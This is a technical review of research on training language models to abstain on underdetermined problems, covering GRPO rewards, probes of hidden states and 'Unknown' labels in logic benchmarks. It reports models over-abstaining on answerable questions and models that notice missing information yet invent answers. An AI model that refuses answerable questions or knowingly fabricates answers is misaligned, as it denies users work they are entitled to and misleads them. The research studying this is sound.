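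The size of the reward does matter when a group also contains correct answers, because it determines how many correct answers it takes for training to discourage abstaining. Pan and colleagues derive an abstention reward that varies with difficulty. If a share c of the group's attempts is correct, the reward is 1 − 2c. Every attempt at an underdetermined problem fails, so abstaining earns 1 under this formula and 0 under the usual ternary reward. Both values would produce the same advantage under ordinary GRPO normalisation.

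Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use such a version and derive how strongly a group pushes the model towards one of two verdicts. Applied to abstaining and answering, the average push is

(G − 1) × p(1 − p) × d

Here a larger d does help on average, but at p = 0.0003 d would have to be more than 800 times larger than at p = 0.5 to give the same average push. That push would also come from a few groups with very large advantages, which would probably make training unstable.

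A reward can, in principle, be strong enough to make rare abstention common. Wu and colleagues derive the optimal policy for a single question when training combines a reward with a KL penalty. This policy multiplies the odds of a rewarded response by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. With d = 1 and λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, enough to raise abstention from 0.03% to 87%. A policy that abstains often would therefore score well even after the penalty, but a model that rarely abstains and learns from its own samples has few chances to move towards it.

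### Slow growth, then fast

The push depends on p(1 − p) because a model can learn to prefer abstaining over answering only from a group that contains both. The push acts on the log-odds of abstaining, ln(p/(1 − p)). Reinforcing a sampled abstention makes the next one more likely, so the growth in abstention speeds up.

We can estimate how long the slow part lasts by assuming that the log-odds of abstaining rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) and that nothing else affects them. A model that starts with an abstention rate of 0.03% then needs about 240 times as much training to reach 50% as one that starts at 9.4%. About 90% of that training is spent going from 0.03% to 0.3%, and less than 0.5% is spent going from 9.4% to 50%. When abstention is this rare, halving the starting rate roughly doubles the training required.

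GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but learning still starts slowly. In Che and colleagues' analysis, where answering is the rare choice, the push is still proportional to the rare choice's probability when that choice appears less than about once per group, and grows with the square root of the probability above that level. For groups of eight, the threshold is a probability of about 12.5%.

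A flat abstention rate early in training therefore doesn't show that the reward is failing, because the rate could be growing tenfold and still look like zero on a graph. But with only 19 useful groups, chance can determine how the run begins.

The fast phase also has risks. *KARL* (2026) reports that, in experiments on factual questions, a fixed ternary reward led to excessive abstention early in training and then to an irreversible collapse, while right-or-wrong rewards suppressed abstention entirely.

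### How abstention spreads between prompts

The estimate above treats each prompt separately. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts can also make it more likely to abstain on others where it has never abstained. This could shorten the slow phase considerably.

Bottman and Oblomkov give a formula for the spread. To a first approximation, one training step changes the log-odds on prompt j by

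η × Σ (push from prompt i) × (overlap between prompts i and j)

where η is the learning rate and the sum covers the prompts in the batch. The overlap is the inner product of two gradients, which indicates how far a change made for one prompt carries over to the other. Prompt j may contribute no push of its own and still move.

They measured the overlap on logic problems. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a goal, and the model has to say whether the goal is derivable. The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, further trained on this task with SFT. On average, the overlap between a derivable and an underivable problem was 1.03 times the overlap between two underivable ones. So before reinforcement learning, an update moved the verdict on every problem in the same direction and by nearly the same amount.

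If abstention behaves similarly, a few easy prompts could supply most of the push toward abstaining. Suppose that 100 of 8,000 underdetermined problems have an obviously missing number, and that the model abstains 9.4% of the time on those 100 and 0.03% of the time on the rest. Summing p(1 − p), where p is the probability of abstaining on a problem, gives about 8.5 for the 100 easy problems and 2.4 for the other 7,900. The easy problems therefore supply more than three times as much push as the rest combined, and if the overlap is strong, that push also reaches the hard problems.

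Che and colleagues observed a rapid spread of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained on a mix of factual questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. On held-out high-accuracy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions only, and the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

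The abstention spread to questions the model should have answered. Bottman and Oblomkov saw something similar when they trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to label programs as correct or buggy. The model, already instruction-tuned and fine-tuned for the task, initially recognised 80% of correct programs. They then ran reinforcement learning on buggy programs alone, and after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model trained to abstain using only underdetermined problems could start abstaining on answerable ones too.

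The mixture needs solvable problems to prevent this, but they also make the model less likely to abstain on underdetermined ones. In the logic experiments, this effect was strongest early on. With modest rewards for a valid "underivable" verdict, the model's accuracy on underivable problems fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. A model that almost never abstains at the start has much less room for such a dip.

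Raising the reward to overcome the pull can also backfire. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this with two coding models, computing advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. With a high reward for finding bugs, the share of correct programs that the models recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other after 100 steps.

### Why pass@k says little about abstention

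Lucky successes at large k are a far greater risk for abstention than for mathematics, because the same short phrase counts as a success on every underdetermined problem. A model that says "I don't know" in 0.03% of its responses, whatever the question, has a pass@8192 of about 91% on these problems. It would also produce the phrase at least once on about 91% of solvable problems, so the score shows only that the model can produce the phrase.

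Wu and colleagues warn that even infrequent false acceptances can distort results when researchers draw very large samples. A grader that accepts a random "I don't know" makes this kind of mistake, and with more sampling, pass@k approaches 100% for any model that ever produces the phrase.

Requiring a justification makes pass@k more informative, but a model can still be right by luck. The sprint problem from the opening section involves three quantities: the number of sprints a day, the number of days and the length of each sprint. A model that always claimed one of them was missing, and picked at random, would correctly name the length a third of the time. Within ten attempts it would almost certainly be right at least once. Testing the model on the complete version of the problem would reveal that it was guessing, because nothing is missing from that version.

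### Measuring whether abstention is accurate

A better basic measure is the gap between the abstention rate and the false abstention rate. A model that abstains on 60% of underdetermined problems and 55% of solvable ones has a gap of only 5 points. A model that abstains on 30% of underdetermined problems and 2% of solvable ones has a gap of 28 points, despite its lower abstention rate. Always abstaining and never abstaining both give a gap of zero.

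Paired problems make the comparison fairer. Bottman and Oblomkov create each underivable problem from a derivable one by changing a single item in one rule. Both versions have the same facts, number of rules and length, so a model can't use length to tell them apart. Deleting a number from a word problem matches the versions less closely, since it may leave an oddly phrased sentence that reveals the deletion.

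The gap can still mislead when researchers compare a model before and after training. Suppose the starting model abstains on 0.3% of underdetermined problems and 0.03% of solvable ones. If training multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 332 on both, the rates become 50% and 9%, and the gap grows from 0.27 percentage points to 41. The larger gap looks like a new ability, but this is sharpening. The model has become much more useful, but it is no better at telling the problems apart, because the odds of abstaining remain ten times higher on underdetermined problems than on solvable ones.

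Researchers can check for this by looking at the odds ratio as well as the gap. Very low rates are hard to estimate, which is another reason to test the starting model with prompts that encourage abstention.

Justified abstention adds evidence that neither rate provides. For the sprint problem, a grader can compare the model's explanation with the number the researchers removed. In the logic problems, the model must support "underivable" by listing everything that follows from the facts and rules, and a program checks that the list is complete and excludes the goal. This is close to a justified abstention because none of the rules implies that anything is false, so an underivable goal could be either true or false.

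It also matters whether training rewards the model's reason for abstaining or only the decision to abstain. In Wu and colleagues' idealised calculation, training raises the probability of all rewarded responses by the same factor. If one abstention in ten names the missing number and the reward treats all abstentions alike, one in ten will still name it after training.

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments fit that prediction. At the start, 77% of the model's "underivable" answers came with a valid list. Some runs rewarded that verdict only if the list was valid. Matching runs rewarded it at random, regardless of the list, with the same average reward at the start. In the two comparisons where the model kept giving the verdict often, the share with a valid list rose to 86% and 87% when the reward depended on the list, and ended at 77% when it didn't.

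## Being able to tell that no conclusion follows, and being disposed to say so

A model that answers an underdetermined problem may have failed to detect that information is missing, or may have detected this and answered anyway. Training would have to improve the model's capability to tell underdetermined problems from solvable ones in the first case, and its disposition to act on that distinction in its final answer in the second.

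Suppose a model computes a score for how likely it is that a problem lacks information, and abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. The capability is how far apart the scores of underdetermined and solvable problems are, and the disposition is where the threshold is set. Suppose also that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the mean for underdetermined problems is two standard deviations higher. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean for solvable problems, the model abstains on 16% of underdetermined problems and 0.1% of solvable ones. Lowering the threshold by two standard deviations raises these rates to 84% and 16%, even though the model separates the two kinds of problem no better than before.

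*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models that, when no conclusion follows, they may ask for the missing premise or give a conditional answer as well as say "I don't know". When the length of James's sprints is missing, for example, a good conditional answer is "9L metres a week, where L is the length of each sprint in metres".

### Three test cases

A model that abstains on every question is clearly disposed to abstain, but its answers don't show whether it can tell which questions are unanswerable. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) made two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, abstain on nearly every question by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. The models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones.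 Yet a simple classifier that read the unaltered activations could tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 84 out of 100 for Llama and 82 for Gemma.

The opposite case is a model that notes the missing premise and then guesses. Fan and colleagues give examples in which reasoning models write at great length about such a problem and then invent an answer, while models without reasoning training soon point out the gap. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in five reasoning models, none of them a base model, using the altered competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The models correctly abstained on 18–52% of the problems and invented an answer to 17–29%. On the remaining 31–54%, they were still reasoning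 when they ran out of tokens, sometimes after remarking that information seemed to be missing.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. The models then abstained on 19–47% of the problems for which they had invented an answer when uninterrupted, and on 53–85% of those they had never finished. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, they usually explained correctly, but that question already reveals that the problem is unanswerable. A passing doubt is also weak evidence that a model can recognize unanswerable problems, unless it expresses such doubt less often about solvable ones.

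Finally, a model may abstain correctly but name the wrong gap. It might decline the sprint problem by claiming that the number of days is missing, when the text states it. Such an abstention is not justified. If the model still answers solvable problems, it does distinguish the two kinds, but perhaps by a quirk of wording that other problems lack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 21% of unanswerable problems and gave the right reason in 92% of those cases. When the researchers interrupted its reasoning with a warning that information might be missing, it abstained on 74% but gave the right reason in only 84% of those cases.

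### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues measured the note-then-guess failure directly, and call it the detection-to-abstention gap. They use three rates, all calculated on underdetermined questions:

- The detection rate is the share of responses whose reasoning recognises that information is missing or ambiguous.
- The abstention rate is the share whose final answer abstains.
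- Abstention at detection is the share of the detecting responses that go on to abstain.

They calculate the third by dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate. This is valid only if the model also detects the gap in every response where it abstains, which was true of all 200 abstentions they checked by hand.

A language model judged the responses. For detection, it received the question, a statement that necessary information was missing, and the response, then answered yes or no with a brief reason. A separate prompt classified the final answer as an abstention or not. That prompt included the correct label, which could bias the verdict. Five annotators labelled 300 responses for each task, and the judge agreed with them on about 96% in both. The judge used during training applied a stricter definition of abstaining. Its instructions treat a formula with variables as an answer,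 so "9L metres" would earn no reward.

Gu and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had both already learned to reason at length. They trained both models with plain GRPO on a mixture of complete problems and problems with a premise removed, then tested them on similar problems and on four parts of AbstentionBench, which cover history, mathematics, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. They also tested the original models with a prompt telling them to check first whether all the necessary information was there. The false abstention rates below are calculated from the share of solvable questions that each model answered.

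| Model and method | Detection | Abstention | Abstention at detection | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, prompt only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen, plain GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek, before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek, prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 0.4% |
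| DeepSeek, plain GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 7.6% |

Gu and colleagues give two figures for Qwen's detection rate after plain GRPO, 77.8% in their text and 69.4% in their results tables. Only 69.4% is consistent with the 91.7% they report for abstention at detection.

Before training, Qwen detected the gap but answered anyway on about 32% of the questions, and DeepSeek did so on about 27%. If GRPO had only made each model act on the gaps it already detected, abstention could have risen to at most 52.9% for Qwen and 45.3% for DeepSeek. That would account for roughly three quarters of each model's gain. After training, Qwen exceeded its limit by 11 points and DeepSeek by 7, so both must also have detected gaps more often.

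A model that notices gaps more often after training hasn't necessarily gained a new capability. The detection rate describes individual responses, and a model that spots a gap in three attempts out of ten can already spot it. Gu and colleagues don't report how often at least one of many samples from the starting models would have detected the gap.

The prompt gives a better indication, because without any training it produced as much abstention as plain GRPO in DeepSeek and slightly more in Qwen, with similar false abstention rates. So on these questions, plain GRPO mostly changed what the models did by default. Only DeepSeek's detection rate counts against this reading, since it was 8 points higher after GRPO than with the prompt. A better prompt might have closed that gap, but nobody has shown that it would.

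### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues' own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the given information and what it has to find, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and abstain. In one of their examples, Jenny gives away a third and then a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the model has to work out how many slices are left. In its verdict, the model notes that the number of slices in the whole pizza isn't given.

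The models first learned this format through SFT on 1,091 examples written by another language model. GRPO followed, with a reward that adds up four parts:

- **Format:** 1 if the response follows the required layout, otherwise 0.
- **Consistency:** 1 if the final answer agrees with the verdict, otherwise 0.
- **Task:** the outcome reward described earlier, which gives 1 for a warranted abstention and 0 for a guess at an underdetermined problem. This part counts only if the response has earned the first two.
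- **Length:** between −0.1 and 0.1, for unsuccessful responses only. It favours shorter responses when the model has failed to abstain, and longer ones when it has failed to solve a solvable problem.

On an underdetermined problem, a well-formed abstention therefore earns a reward of 3. A guess earns about 2 if the model first judged the problem answerable and about 1 if it judged it unanswerable, so the model loses more by recognizing that the problem is unanswerable and guessing anyway than by failing to recognize it.

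After this training, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they detected that a question was unanswerable. Much of this is due to the format, which makes a model stop after writing "unanswerable" and so leaves it little opportunity to guess. Responses to underdetermined questions also shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. But both models also abstained more often on solvable questions. The share of solvable questions answered correctly fell from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen and from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek.

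The bell-curve picture gives a rough way to check whether DeepSeek's detection rate of 88.7% reflects a large gain in capability. Under that picture, an abstention rate and a false abstention rate together imply a distance between the two sets of scores. For DeepSeek, that distance is about 2.7 standard deviations with the prompt and 2.6 after either plain GRPO or Judge-Then-Solve. For Qwen, it is about 2.7 with the prompt, 2.7 after plain GRPO and 2.2 after Judge-Then-Solve. The untrained models' false abstention rates are too close to zero to give an estimate, but they are compatible with the same distances.

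On this estimate, Judge-Then-Solve lowered the threshold without improving the separation. The odds ratio for DeepSeek supports this, falling from about 185 after plain GRPO to about 94 after Judge-Then-Solve. These calculations are fragile because they depend on small numbers of false abstentions and combine very different datasets, and because Gu and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

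### Reading answerability from hidden states

A model may detect that a question can't be answered without writing this in its reasoning, so researchers look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a question can be answered. If the probe predicts this accurately for new questions, the hidden states contain information about answerability.

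Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested three older instruction-tuned models on questions about a passage of text. They trained each probe on the hidden states of the first response token from 800 examples. The probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions even when the prompt didn't mention that a question might be unanswerable, and a probe trained on one dataset also worked on others. The models' responses also suggested that they could tell the difference. On one dataset, a hint in the prompt raised Flan-T5-xxl's F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions from 5.7 to 85.6.

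Liu and colleagues applied probes to the hidden states of their five models during reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it passed 80% by the end. The late results are hard to interpret, because once a model has written "the operation is undefined", its hidden states will reflect those words.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, avoided this problem by using a probe to read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested six open instruction-tuned models and measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random unanswerable question higher than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. How well the probes transferred to other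 datasets depended on why the questions were unanswerable.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with flawed or missing information | Another such mathematics dataset | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages that lack the answer | Another such passage dataset | 0.77–0.90 |
| Questions nobody can answer | Mathematics with flawed or missing information | 0.46–0.57 |

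Between mathematics and passages, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 in one comparison, and from 0.66 to 0.94 when the researchers read a different layer of some models. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the questions the wrong way round.

Vocabulary can't explain the success on mathematics. One of the datasets pairs each unanswerable problem with a nearly identical answerable one, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.24 on it. A similar classifier scored 0.94 on the questions nobody can answer, so the probes for those questions may have mainly learned to recognise their style. After Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word counts could predict, transfer to mathematics improved noticeably in three of the six models. They leave open whether models represent this kind of unanswerability separately.

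Probes trained on single questions also failed when a user supplied the information over several turns, and classified it as sufficient too early in 74–98% of conversations. A probe trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that counted the user's words. So there is good evidence of a signal for missing information within one type of task, but not of a single signal that works across tasks.

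### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can succeed by reading information that plays no part in what the model writes. Slobodkin and colleagues raise this objection and describe how to test it by erasing the information from the hidden states and checking whether the answers change. Kamiński and colleagues say that their results concern decoding, not causes.

Lavi and colleagues did intervene, by adding and subtracting their vector. Adding it made the models abstain on almost everything, as described above, and subtracting it cut abstention to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones. The vector therefore affects abstention, but they chose it from many candidates because adding it made the models most likely to begin writing the word "unanswerable". It may represent readiness to say that word more than recognition that information is missing. Adding it also raised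 abstention on both kinds of question, as a change in disposition would.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a further reason not to assume that a good probe can also control behaviour. They looked for the direction in three instruction-tuned models' hidden states that best detected a concept, and the one that best changed the models' behaviour when added. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 comparisons. The two were harder to tell apart for "unknown", which they tested on factual questions that have answers. Pushing the models towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18–44 percentage points where the models' wrong answers changed from sample to sample, but by only 2–5 points where the models kept repeating the same wrong answer. Pushing a model this way therefore seems to work mainly where it is already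 unsure.

A signal can also control part of a response without controlling how it ends. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which altering hidden states during reasoning often changed which answer the model mentioned next. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when nothing was altered. This resembles the model that notes a missing premise and then guesses, but the result is at most suggestive because the paper's main causal test failed its own quality check.

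### From latent capability to learned abstention

These findings suggest an argument that reinforcement learning could teach abstention even if it only sharpens a model:

1. The starting model can already separate underdetermined problems from solvable ones.
2. Reinforcement learning can change whether the model acts on that separation.
3. So reinforcement learning can teach the model to abstain accurately without expanding what it can do.

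The second premise has direct support. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, plain GRPO raised abstention at detection from about 40% to 92% in Qwen and 81% in DeepSeek. Research on reasoning in general is also consistent with the premise. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reasoning models mainly learn when to use mechanisms the base model already has. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that training a single vector, added at one layer, can recover a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model. Such a small change is easier to explain as a shift in disposition, though it could still produce a new ability.

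The first premise is the weakest. The models in these detection and probing experiments had all been through instruction tuning or reasoning training, which may have included examples of abstention, so the results don't show that pretraining alone produces the capability. Even these models identified the missing information in only about half of their responses before further training, and the hidden signal transferred unreliably from one kind of missing information to another. The experiments also don't cover formal logic, where a model may have to work through many inferences before it can tell that no conclusion follows.

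A successful probe doesn't fully establish the premise either. Researchers train it on hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, so the labels supply part of the skill, and the model may have no mechanism that connects the same information to its answer. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a case like this with backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A vector taken from the base model's activations triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model, so the base model had the representation but did not use it to backtrack. If answerability works the same way, training would have to build the connection, and whether that counts as sharpening is debatable.

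GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the model abstains in some of its samples, a condition missing from both premises. Gu and colleagues' models met this condition easily, since they already abstained on about a fifth of the questions. A model that detected every gap but never abstained would satisfy the first premise and still not learn to abstain.

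## "Unknown" labels in formal logic tests

Some formal logic tests include abstention as a possible answer. They give a model premises and a statement. The right reply is "True" if the premises entail the statement, "False" if they entail its negation, and "Unknown" if they entail neither. In the last case, a program can often prove that the problem is underdetermined.

Suppose the premises are "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", and the statement is "some artists are chemists". Two small situations are enough to show that the label should be "Unknown":

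- Ana is an artist, a baker and a chemist, and there is nobody else.
- Ana is an artist and a baker, Ben is a baker and a chemist, and there is nobody else.

Both premises hold whether Ana does all three jobs or she and Ben divide them. Some artists are chemists in the first case and none are in the second, so neither "True" nor "False" can be right.

### Open and closed worlds

This reasoning relies on the open-world assumption, under which a statement may be true even though the premises don't prove it. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises don't prove counts as false. People read a railway timetable this way when they conclude that there is no 9:15 train because none is listed. In a closed world, "some artists are chemists" would be false, and "Unknown" would never be the right answer.

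ProofWriter, a widely used set of computer-generated logic problems, has open-world and closed-world versions. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the open-world version. In one of its examples, the premises neither entail nor contradict "Fred is round", so the label is "Unknown", whereas the closed-world label would be "False". Training on closed-world problems would therefore reward a model for giving a definite answer where an open-world test calls for abstention.

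Papers don't always make clear which version of ProofWriter they mean. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists ProofWriter as closed-world in its comparison of datasets. But the ProofWriter question it quotes offers "uncertain" as an answer, and the paper gives the chance score as one in three.

### Four kinds of problem

ProofWriter's premises are short facts and rules, such as "If someone is rough then they chase the bald eagle", built from a vocabulary of about 100 words. Its problems come in five groups, and those in the hardest group need up to five steps of reasoning.

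FOLIO consists of human-written problems, often about real subjects, paired with translations into first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"). In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) count 460 true, 351 false and 393 unknown statements in their extended copy. Because many of the subjects are real, a model may already know whether a statement is true. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the statements without the premises, it still chose the right label for 40% of them.

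JustLogic, their own test, avoids this by filling computer-generated arguments with unrelated real-world sentences. One example has three premises:

- Either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark.
- If relics are artifacts, fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs can bark, fertilizers contain phosphorus.

"Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is then true whichever half of the first premise holds. The test has 7,000 problems, whose proofs use one to seven such arguments. Its third label is "Uncertain". With the premises removed, GPT-4 scored 33.7%, almost exactly chance.

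Syllogisms, like the one about artists and bakers, have two premises that each link a shared term to another term. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 entail at least one conclusion about the two unshared terms. The other 37 (58%) entail none, so the right answer is "nothing follows". The usual test lists eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows", so the model has to find a conclusion or reject all eight, instead of judging one statement.

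### Base models that avoid "nothing follows"

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2, all base models. They turned the 64 syllogisms into 1,920 problems about occupations and sampled 30 responses to each. In the prompt, they listed all nine answers, told the model to choose "nothing follows" if no conclusion followed, and asked it to think step by step.

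On the 27 syllogisms with a conclusion, the two largest models were more accurate than people, and the best reached about 75%. On the other 37, where the correct answer is "nothing follows", the models' accuracy was close to 0%. People also avoid "nothing follows", but far less strongly. A model can therefore almost never sample an answer even when it is a listed option. The 75-token limit on each response may have made this worse, because it left little room to reject eight conclusions.

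Eisape and colleagues also asked the models whether each of the eight conclusions was valid, and counted the result as "nothing follows" if none scored above 50%. The models gave that answer more often with this method, for a substantial share of the syllogisms. This is weak evidence that pretraining alone can produce part of the ability to recognise underdetermined problems, which the detection experiments couldn't establish because they used instruction-tuned models. The evidence is weak because a model that called every conclusion invalid would be right on all 37 syllogisms that have no valid conclusion, and this method was less accurate than free responses on the 27 that do have one.

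Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two model families, Pythia and LLaMA. Instruction tuning made every model better at syllogisms where the correct answer is "nothing follows" and worse at those with a valid conclusion, which is the pattern a greater tendency to answer "nothing follows" would produce. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 70B did best on the "nothing follows" syllogisms, scoring 32.5%, compared with about 41% for people.

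They then tried to teach two base models, Pythia-1.4B and LLaMA-3 8B. Five solved examples in the prompt didn't help the models answer "nothing follows", even when all five had the same logical form as the test problem and therefore the same answer. SFT on syllogisms about made-up words brought both models to near-perfect accuracy on both kinds of problem.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the untrained LLaMA-3 8B chose its conclusions from the pattern of "all", "some" and "no" in the premises. For example, two premises with "some" would lead it to a conclusion with "some". A model that chooses this way always reaches a conclusion, so it never says that nothing follows.

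### Why "Unknown" has no natural chain of thought

Kazemi and colleagues offer another explanation. They tested PaLM 540B, also a base model, on ProofWriter with worked examples in the prompt. It did fairly well when the premises proved or disproved every statement, but had trouble once the test included "Unknown". They argue that there is "no natural chain of thought" for this label. A model can justify "True" by writing out a proof step by step, but to justify "Unknown" it has to show that no proof exists, which no particular sequence of deductions does.

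One way to show this is to search exhaustively. LAMBADA, their method, works backwards from the statement:

1. It checks whether any of the given facts proves or disproves the statement.
2. If none does, it looks for rules whose conclusion matches the statement.
3. It turns the conditions of each matching rule into new statements and repeats the process for each of them.
4. It returns "Unknown" if every rule fails or the search reaches a depth limit.

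The language model carries out each step, and an ordinary program keeps track of the search. On the hardest ProofWriter problems, LAMBADA's accuracy was 44% higher in relative terms than that of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

The other way is to describe two situations, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false, as with Ana and Ben. Eisape and colleagues compared their models with mReasoner, a program that imitates human reasoning. Roughly, it creates a few imaginary people who fit the premises and draws a conclusion from them. It may then search for a counterexample, perhaps by splitting a person who is an artist, a baker and a chemist into two people with different jobs. If it finds one, it answers "nothing follows" or tries a weaker conclusion.

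A language model could write this down in a few lines, so "no natural chain of thought" is a little too strong. But the premises don't indicate which situations to try, and no procedure works in every case in first-order logic, which FOLIO uses. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it may never end.

### When "Unknown" means that the search failed

Kazemi and colleagues found that, with PaLM 540B, LAMBADA sometimes returned "Unknown" for statements that the premises proved or disproved, and chain-of-thought prompting had a larger bias in the same direction. The model's trouble with "Unknown" was therefore partly overuse, and not simply that the label was hard to reach.

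Selection-Inference, a method that repeatedly picks some facts and rules and derives something new from them, wrongly called some provable statements "Unknown" because it had barely searched for a proof. It got five attempts per problem. On these statements, its five deductions were all different only 29% of the time and all the same 7% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found a similar bias in newer models. All ten models they tested were instruction-tuned or trained to reason, and all were more accurate on "Uncertain" than on either other label. The table shows the six that took the full test of 1,050 problems, 35% of which were uncertain. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the false abstention rate, which is the share of true and false statements that the model called "Uncertain".

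| Model | Year | Accuracy on "True" | Accuracy on "False" | Accuracy on "Uncertain" | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 76.5% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B | 2024 | 54.9% | 40.1% | 96.2% | 35% |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 58.1% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 53% |

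GPT-4o-mini answered "Uncertain" on 68% of all problems and was right about half of those times, so its excellent score on problems where "Uncertain" is correct is misleading. GPT-5.5 was right 78% of the time, though it too leaned towards "Uncertain". When it misjudged a true or false statement, it nearly always answered "Uncertain" and very rarely chose the opposite label.

Under the bell-curve picture from the previous section, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini differ mainly in where they set the threshold. Llama3-8B looks much less biased, but the gap between scores for uncertain and settled statements is almost the same in both models, at about 1.4 standard deviations for Llama3-8B and 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini.

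Longer proofs seem to make the bias worse. OpenAI's o1, which took a smaller test, answered "Uncertain" to nine of the ten problems with the longest proofs. A model that does this is probably abstaining because it couldn't work out the answer, but the label means that nobody could from these premises.

The bias also makes it hard to interpret improvements on "Unknown". Abi Akl and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Flan-T5, a small instruction-tuned model, on 800 FOLIO problems. When they added a formal version of each problem to the English one, the smaller model became more accurate on "Unknown". For the larger model, they say in one place that the combination beat English alone and in another that the two tied. The larger model was also less accurate on "True" with the combination than with English alone, so any gain may have come from answering "Unknown" more often. The test contained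 only 69 statements labeled "Unknown".

The syllogism and JustLogic results point in opposite directions, and no experiment has isolated the reason. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 540B was a base model and still overused "Unknown". The task probably matters more. A model can answer "Unknown" when it finds no proof of a given statement, but when it has to pick from eight conclusions, it can usually find one that sounds plausible.

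### Clues that give the label away

The high scores on "Uncertain" come partly from how JustLogic generates its problems. A true or false statement is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its content always appears in the premises. For an uncertain statement, the generator picks a different sentence on the same topic. After the argument about phosphorus, this might be some other fact about fertilizers that the premises never mention. A model can detect that the content is missing without doing any logic.

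Chen and colleagues tested how well such clues predict the label. Their simple rule answers "Uncertain" if the statement's content is missing from the premises, and otherwise chooses "True" or "False" from the negation words. The rule scored 71.8% from the text alone. With access to the generator's own symbols, it scored 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten models. The wording of the statements is also a clue, because the generator wraps nearly all true and false statements in a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 38% of uncertain ones.

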